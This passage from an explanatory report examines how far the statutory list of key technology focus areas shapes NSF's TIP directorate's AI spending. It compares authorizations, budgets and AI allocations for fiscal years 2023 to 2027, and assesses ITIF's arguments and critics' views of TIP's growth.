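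NSF promised to use measurements of TIP's results in the next roadmap. One measure under consideration was growth in non-government investment in the activities TIP funds. This measure could work well for a neglected technology, but it would be a poor guide in AI, where private investment might have grown without TIP's funding.

An outside assessment by the National Academy of Public Administration (2024), an independent nonprofit that advises governments on management, doesn't settle whether AI was the right choice either. Congress ordered it to find out whether NSF had set TIP up to do its job effectively, and the five-person panel published its report in January 2024, before the roadmap came out. Its first recommendation was that TIP establish "a formal, integrated strategic management process", and the others covered staffing, partnerships, resources and cooperation with other directorates.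 Erwin Gianchandani, who heads TIP, welcomed the advice and said work on it had begun.

After TIP has operated for six years, the NSF Director must arrange for the National Academies to assess its effect on the focus areas and recommend funding levels. NSF created the directorate in March 2022, so the assessment would come due in 2028.

### Is a new roadmap in preparation?

NSF has not announced a new TIP Roadmap. The next five-year vision was due to Congress by August 9, 2026, under subsection (c). NSF separately promised to update the roadmap every three years, which would put the next update in 2027 if it counts from publication. NSF could have sent Congress a new vision privately, because subsection (c) doesn't require publication. But Gianchandani mentioned neither a new roadmap nor any findings from APTO in NSF's mid-2026 letter reviewing TIP's first four years.

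The June 2025 consultation could supply material for one, since its ranking questions overlap with the 2024 analysis, but the National Science Foundation did not mention the roadmap in its notice.

TIP released another plan in late 2025, NSF's *Roadmap for Workforce Development*, and took comments on it until January 15, 2026. It develops the training side of the earlier roadmap and doesn't replace that roadmap's four near-term priorities. NSF named AI, biotechnology and quantum technology among the sectors it wanted to prepare workers for. Quantum technology was not one of the four priorities, but in May 2026 TIP made quantum systems one of the first two topics for X-Labs, its new program for large, high-risk research projects.

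## How far does the list decide where TIP's AI money goes?

The list has little direct control over TIP's AI spending. It is broad enough to cover almost any AI work TIP might want to fund, but it sets aside no money for AI. TIP planned to spend $72.2 million on AI in fiscal year 2024, according to NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*. That was 12% of the directorate's budget and 11% of NSF's total for AI. Applicants choose the technology in a large part of TIP's programs, and the priorities of the White House and NSF's leaders seem to explain the rest better than the list's ten areas do.

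### What Congress authorized and what TIP received

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues in *Congress Should Fully Fund NSF’s TIP Directorate to Make America More Competitive* that Congress authorized $20 billion for TIP for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 but appropriated just $410 million, though both figures need explaining.

In NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the authorizations for TIP itself add up to $16.3 billion over the five years. A separate line lists another $4 billion for fellowships and traineeships under section 10393, which is in the part of the Act on TIP. Together they come to $20.3 billion, which is probably how ITIF and others arrive at $20 billion.

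The $410 million, which ITIF describes as supplemental money from the CHIPS and Science Act on top of regular yearly appropriations, is not TIP's budget. Nearly half of it is probably the $200 million that Division A of the Act provides over five years to train semiconductor workers, which NSF lists separately from TIP's budget. The source of the rest is less clear.

ITIF says TIP's total funding had reached $2.1 billion, which matches the sum of its budgets for 2023 to 2025. But ITIF compares this with the authorization for all five years and concludes that TIP has received about 10% of the intended money. Congress had authorized $8.4 billion for TIP in those three years, so the directorate had received about a quarter of that amount, which is still a large shortfall.

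The table below uses NSF's figures for the authorizations and for 2024, 2025 and 2027. The budgets for 2023 and 2026 come from Widder (2026), a critical essay on TIP's growth published in *IMHO*.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for TIP | TIP's budget | Share of authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1,500 million | About $880 million | 59% |
| 2024 | $3,350 million | $618 million | 18% |
| 2025 | $3,550 million | $618 million | 17% |
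| 2026 | $3,800 million | $901 million | 24% |
| 2027 | $4,100 million | $350 million (requested) | 9% |

The administration also requested $350 million for TIP for 2026, a 43% cut, but TIP received more than twice that amount. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion instead of the requested $3.9 billion, but it didn't set TIP's share. Congress generally appropriates money to NSF's research account as a whole, and neither committee's bill for 2026 set a sum for any research directorate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026).

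According to Widder, lawmakers told NSF in the final agreement for 2026 to spread the money equitably and not to let any directorate fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. NSF cut all six older research directorates by more than that and raised TIP's budget by 46%, from a research account the same size as in 2024. Congress's authorization and the administration's request were both poor predictors of TIP's budget.

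The same could happen in 2027. House appropriators backed a 20% cut to NSF, while the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a modest increase in draft bills released on November 12, 2026 (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Negotiations were continuing as temporary funding neared its December 11 expiry, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Even a 20% cut from the 2026 level would leave NSF with about $7 billion, far above the $3.96 billion in regular funding that the administration requested. TIP's share of any of these totals would still depend mostly on NSF.

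### How much TIP spends on AI

Congress told TIP to advance AI, but TIP is a fairly small funder of it within NSF. NSF planned to spend $635.7 million on AI across the agency in 2024, with more than half of that, $342.2 million, in the computing directorate, which funds most of the basic research in computer science. The directorates for engineering and for mathematical and physical sciences each had slightly more AI money than TIP.

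NSF's AI total then rose to $965.2 million in 2025, according to its 2027 request. If TIP kept its 11% share, it would have had about $110 million for AI. This is a rough guess, because TIP's total budget didn't grow in 2025 and some of NSF's increase may have come from counting existing work differently.

The budget category also differs slightly from the first focus area. NSF describes it as AI "including machine learning, autonomy, and related foci", which is nearly the statute's wording, but also includes next-generation hardware, robotics and autonomous systems. NSF's own roadmap had placed much of this under areas 2 and 4. NSF also warns that the sums for different topics may overlap, so adding them could count some awards twice.

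With that caution, NSF's figures for TIP make it possible to compare AI with the other technologies.

| Topic in NSF's budget | Closest focus area | Near-term priority in the roadmap? | TIP's 2024 plan | TIP's 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | Yes | $72.2 million | $72.2 million |
| Clean energy | 9 | No | $49.1 million | None |
| Biotechnology | 7 | Yes | $48.6 million | $36.7 million |
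| Advanced manufacturing | 4 | No | $38.5 million | $29.9 million |
| Microelectronics and semiconductors | 2 | No | $35.4 million | $28.6 million |
| Quantum information science | 3 | No | $27.1 million | $27.1 million |
| Advanced wireless | 6 | Yes | $21.5 million | $15.9 million |

In the 2024 plan, AI had the most funding of these topics and advanced wireless had the least, although advanced communications was one of the roadmap's four near-term priorities. NSF published the roadmap that same year, so the plan mostly shows how TIP divided its funding before the roadmap could influence it.

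The 2026 request is a better test of the roadmap's influence, and it didn't match the roadmap very well. The administration proposed no cuts to AI or quantum technology, but it proposed cutting biotechnology and wireless, two of the roadmap's priorities, by about a quarter each. AI's share of TIP's budget would have risen from 12% to 21% with no increase in AI funding, because the rest of the directorate's budget would have shrunk so much. NSF highlighted AI, quantum technology and biotechnology in its description of TIP's plans, although the roadmap had left quantum out.

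NSF went further in its 2027 request by making AI and quantum technology "Frontier Initiatives", its label for the areas it considers of the highest strategic importance. It also added biotechnology and advanced materials and manufacturing as "focal points". Advanced communications and data storage, the other two priorities from 2024, are in neither group. NSF said the new arrangement resulted from a review of its whole portfolio and cited a White House memorandum on research priorities.

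All of these technologies are on the statutory list, so NSF could replace half of its near-term priorities without changing the list or making an exception to it. The ten areas set a very wide limit, and the choices that affect AI's budget fall well within it.

Congress didn't adopt the 2026 request, so these figures show what the administration wanted, which may differ from what TIP spent. Being a favored technology also offers only relative protection from cuts. In its 2027 request, NSF proposed to spend 32% less on AI than in 2025 and to cut the agency's regular funding by 55%.

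### The programs in which applicants choose the field

America's Seed Fund, NSF's name for its two small business programs, accounted for $251.8 million of TIP's $617.9 million in 2025, or 41%. Separate legislation determined the fund's size by requiring NSF to devote 3.2% of its research funds to one program and 0.45% to the other. Adding AI to the list of focus areas or removing it would not change either percentage.

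The fund is open to any technology, so a company with a machine learning product competes with companies making sensors or new materials. I-Corps is also open to any field. So was Partnerships for Innovation, which helped researchers turn discoveries into products, but ITIF reported in 2025 that NSF had ended it.

These programs are older than the list. When NSF created TIP in March 2022, five months before the Act, it moved its small business programs, I-Corps, Partnerships for Innovation and the Convergence Accelerator into the new directorate. Widder puts their combined value in 2021 at $369 million, about 60% of TIP's 2024 budget. So when Congress gave TIP a list of technologies, the directorate already had large commitments to programs that had no such list.

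AI still gets money this way. In its 2027 request, NSF named America's Seed Fund, I-Corps and the Regional Innovation Engines as ways to continue its translational work on AI. If more AI companies apply and win, the field's share of TIP's money rises without anyone at the directorate deciding that it should. Reviewers have some influence through the applications they favor, but they can only choose among those they receive.

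The seed fund may not remain such a large part of TIP. The legal authority for both programs lapsed on September 30, 2025, and a bill to renew them was pending in the House when NSF published its 2027 request in April 2026. The request included $108.5 million for the fund, or 31% of TIP's proposed budget.

### Does the law limit TIP to the listed areas?

ITIF writes that under Subtitle G of the Act, TIP may award grants only for research in the key technology focus areas. If that were true, any proposal outside the list would be ineligible.

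The statute doesn't support ITIF's reading. The lists in section 10387 are meant to "guide" TIP's activities, and subsection (d)(4) expressly allows limited investments outside them. TIP's purpose of supporting use-inspired and translational research, which ITIF itself mentions, doesn't depend on a particular technology. If ITIF's reading were right, it would be hard to explain why TIP runs technology-agnostic programs.

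ITIF is closer to correct about the Engines, whose statutory purpose refers to the focus areas, but that reference doesn't favor AI over the other nine.

The list has more influence when TIP writes a call for proposals in a chosen technology. One such call, Use-Inspired Acceleration of Protein Design, was for research that uses AI to design proteins and enzymes. A call like this sets the subject before anyone applies. But TIP's staff must first choose the technology, and section 10387 does not rank the technologies by priority.

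TIP also labels awards by focus area in its Investment Explorer, an online tool for looking up what the directorate has funded. The labels help users find AI projects in programs without AI in their titles. But they describe money TIP has already awarded, and a large AI total could reflect deliberate choices or just many good AI applicants. ITIF has urged TIP to make its data more transparent and easier for computers to read, which would help outsiders distinguish between these explanations.

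### TIP's AI programs in 2026

AI-Ready America is the broadest of TIP's recent AI efforts. NSF describes it as a program to give individuals, communities and businesses practical experience with AI, with contributions from companies and philanthropies. It mainly teaches people to *use* AI, so TIP could justify it under the statutory challenge on workforce development and skills gaps even if AI were not among the ten technologies.

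X-Labs is much larger. Widder describes it as a $1.5 billion initiative that awards each team $10 million to $50 million a year and appears nowhere in the 2026 appropriation. TIP pays the teams as they reach agreed milestones, under contracts exempt from the rules for ordinary NSF grants. The design closely resembles the "Tech Labs" in NSF's 2027 request, which would support full-time teams working on engineering-heavy problems that hold back a technology.

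One of the X-Labs calls is on AI for physical systems. A single team at the top of the funding range would receive $50 million a year, equal to 69% of what TIP planned to spend on AI in 2024. With awards that large, the choice of a few topics and winners could affect AI's share of the budget far more than AI's place on the list does. The call also overlaps two focus areas, since a team could describe its project as AI or as robotics. STRIDE, a TIP challenge on efficient AI and data centers, similarly overlaps AI and computing hardware.

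The Tech Accelerators are a useful comparison because their first topics include agricultural technology and ocean technology, neither of which the list names. NSF intends each accelerator to invest in teams that can bring early research in a particular emerging technology to market. TIP could probably fit most of the work under biotechnology, robotics or disaster prevention, and treat the rest as a limited investment outside the list. But someone who started from the ten focus areas and looked for the most obvious gaps would be unlikely to choose oceans and farming. TIP seems to have chosen the subjects for other reasons and relied on the list's breadth to accommodate them.

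### What became of responsible AI

The roadmap's proposal for responsible AI is hard to find in TIP's later plans. In the TIP chapter of its 2026 request, NSF promised testbeds where researchers could try out AI in "secure, real-world environments," as well as automated laboratories that scientists could program remotely. The chapter doesn't mention safety, trustworthiness, responsible AI or TIP's Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) program.

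Some of the technical work continues elsewhere in NSF. For 2027 the agency listed the "interpretability, control and robustness of AI-based decision-making" and the relationship between AI and cybersecurity among the subjects of its foundational AI research. It gives no separate sum for any of these. Since NSF describes the work as foundational, the computing directorate will probably handle much of it.

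TIP's testbeds could still do part of what the roadmap intended. NSF wants them to speed up the evaluation of AI as well as its design and deployment. An evaluation could include a search for dangerous failures, or it could be limited to whether a product works well enough to sell.

### Whether TIP should get more of NSF's money

ITIF bases its case for a larger TIP on competition with China. By its figures, research and development spending grew by 8.9% a year in China between 2019 and 2023 and by 4.7% in the United States. ITIF argues that NSF has long rewarded academic publications over usable technology, and that TIP corrects this by involving industry from the start. It asked Congress for at least $1 billion for TIP in 2026, then another $1 billion each year until the annual budget reached $4 billion. ITIF concedes that even the first increase would pay for new opportunities in only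 a handful of the ten areas.

The comparison with China covers all research spending, public and private. It shows that the United States has a strong competitor, but not what an extra dollar at TIP would achieve, least of all in AI, where companies already spend so much. ITIF's evidence on results is also weaker than it sounds. ITIF cites TIP's claim that the Engines have returned ten times the taxpayers' money, but NSF's own figures are for commitments from companies, nonprofits and governments, which total more than $1.5 billion against an initial $135 million for nine Engines. Those commitments suggest that local partners take the program seriously, but they don't measure what the regions have gained.

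TIP's 2026 budget of $901 million was close to what ITIF wanted, but ITIF had asked Congress for additional money. Instead, according to Widder, the six older research directorates lost $860 million between 2024 and 2026, or 16% of their combined budgets. TIP's gain of $283 million accounts for about a third of that loss, and most of the rest went to other NSF activities, including polar programs and support services.

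During the year, NSF also withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). Agency insiders suspected that money from the research cuts was going to X-Labs. NSF declined to comment when *Science* magazine asked about the cuts, and the connection remains unproven.

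Some critics object to the purpose of the change as well as the amounts. Julia Phillips, a former member of the National Science Board, said it showed "a total lack of understanding of how science is done", as quoted in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*. She argues that NSF exists to support discovery research, and that new technology depends on it. A defender of TIP could reply that discoveries don't turn into products by themselves, which is why Congress created a directorate for that work. Both can be right, and the disagreement is about how much money each kind of work should get at the other's expense.

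The computing directorate supplied more than half of NSF's AI money in 2024, and it is one of the six directorates that lost funding. If NSF pays for TIP's growth by cutting the computing directorate's budget, the agency could easily end up spending less on AI overall, even if TIP spends more.
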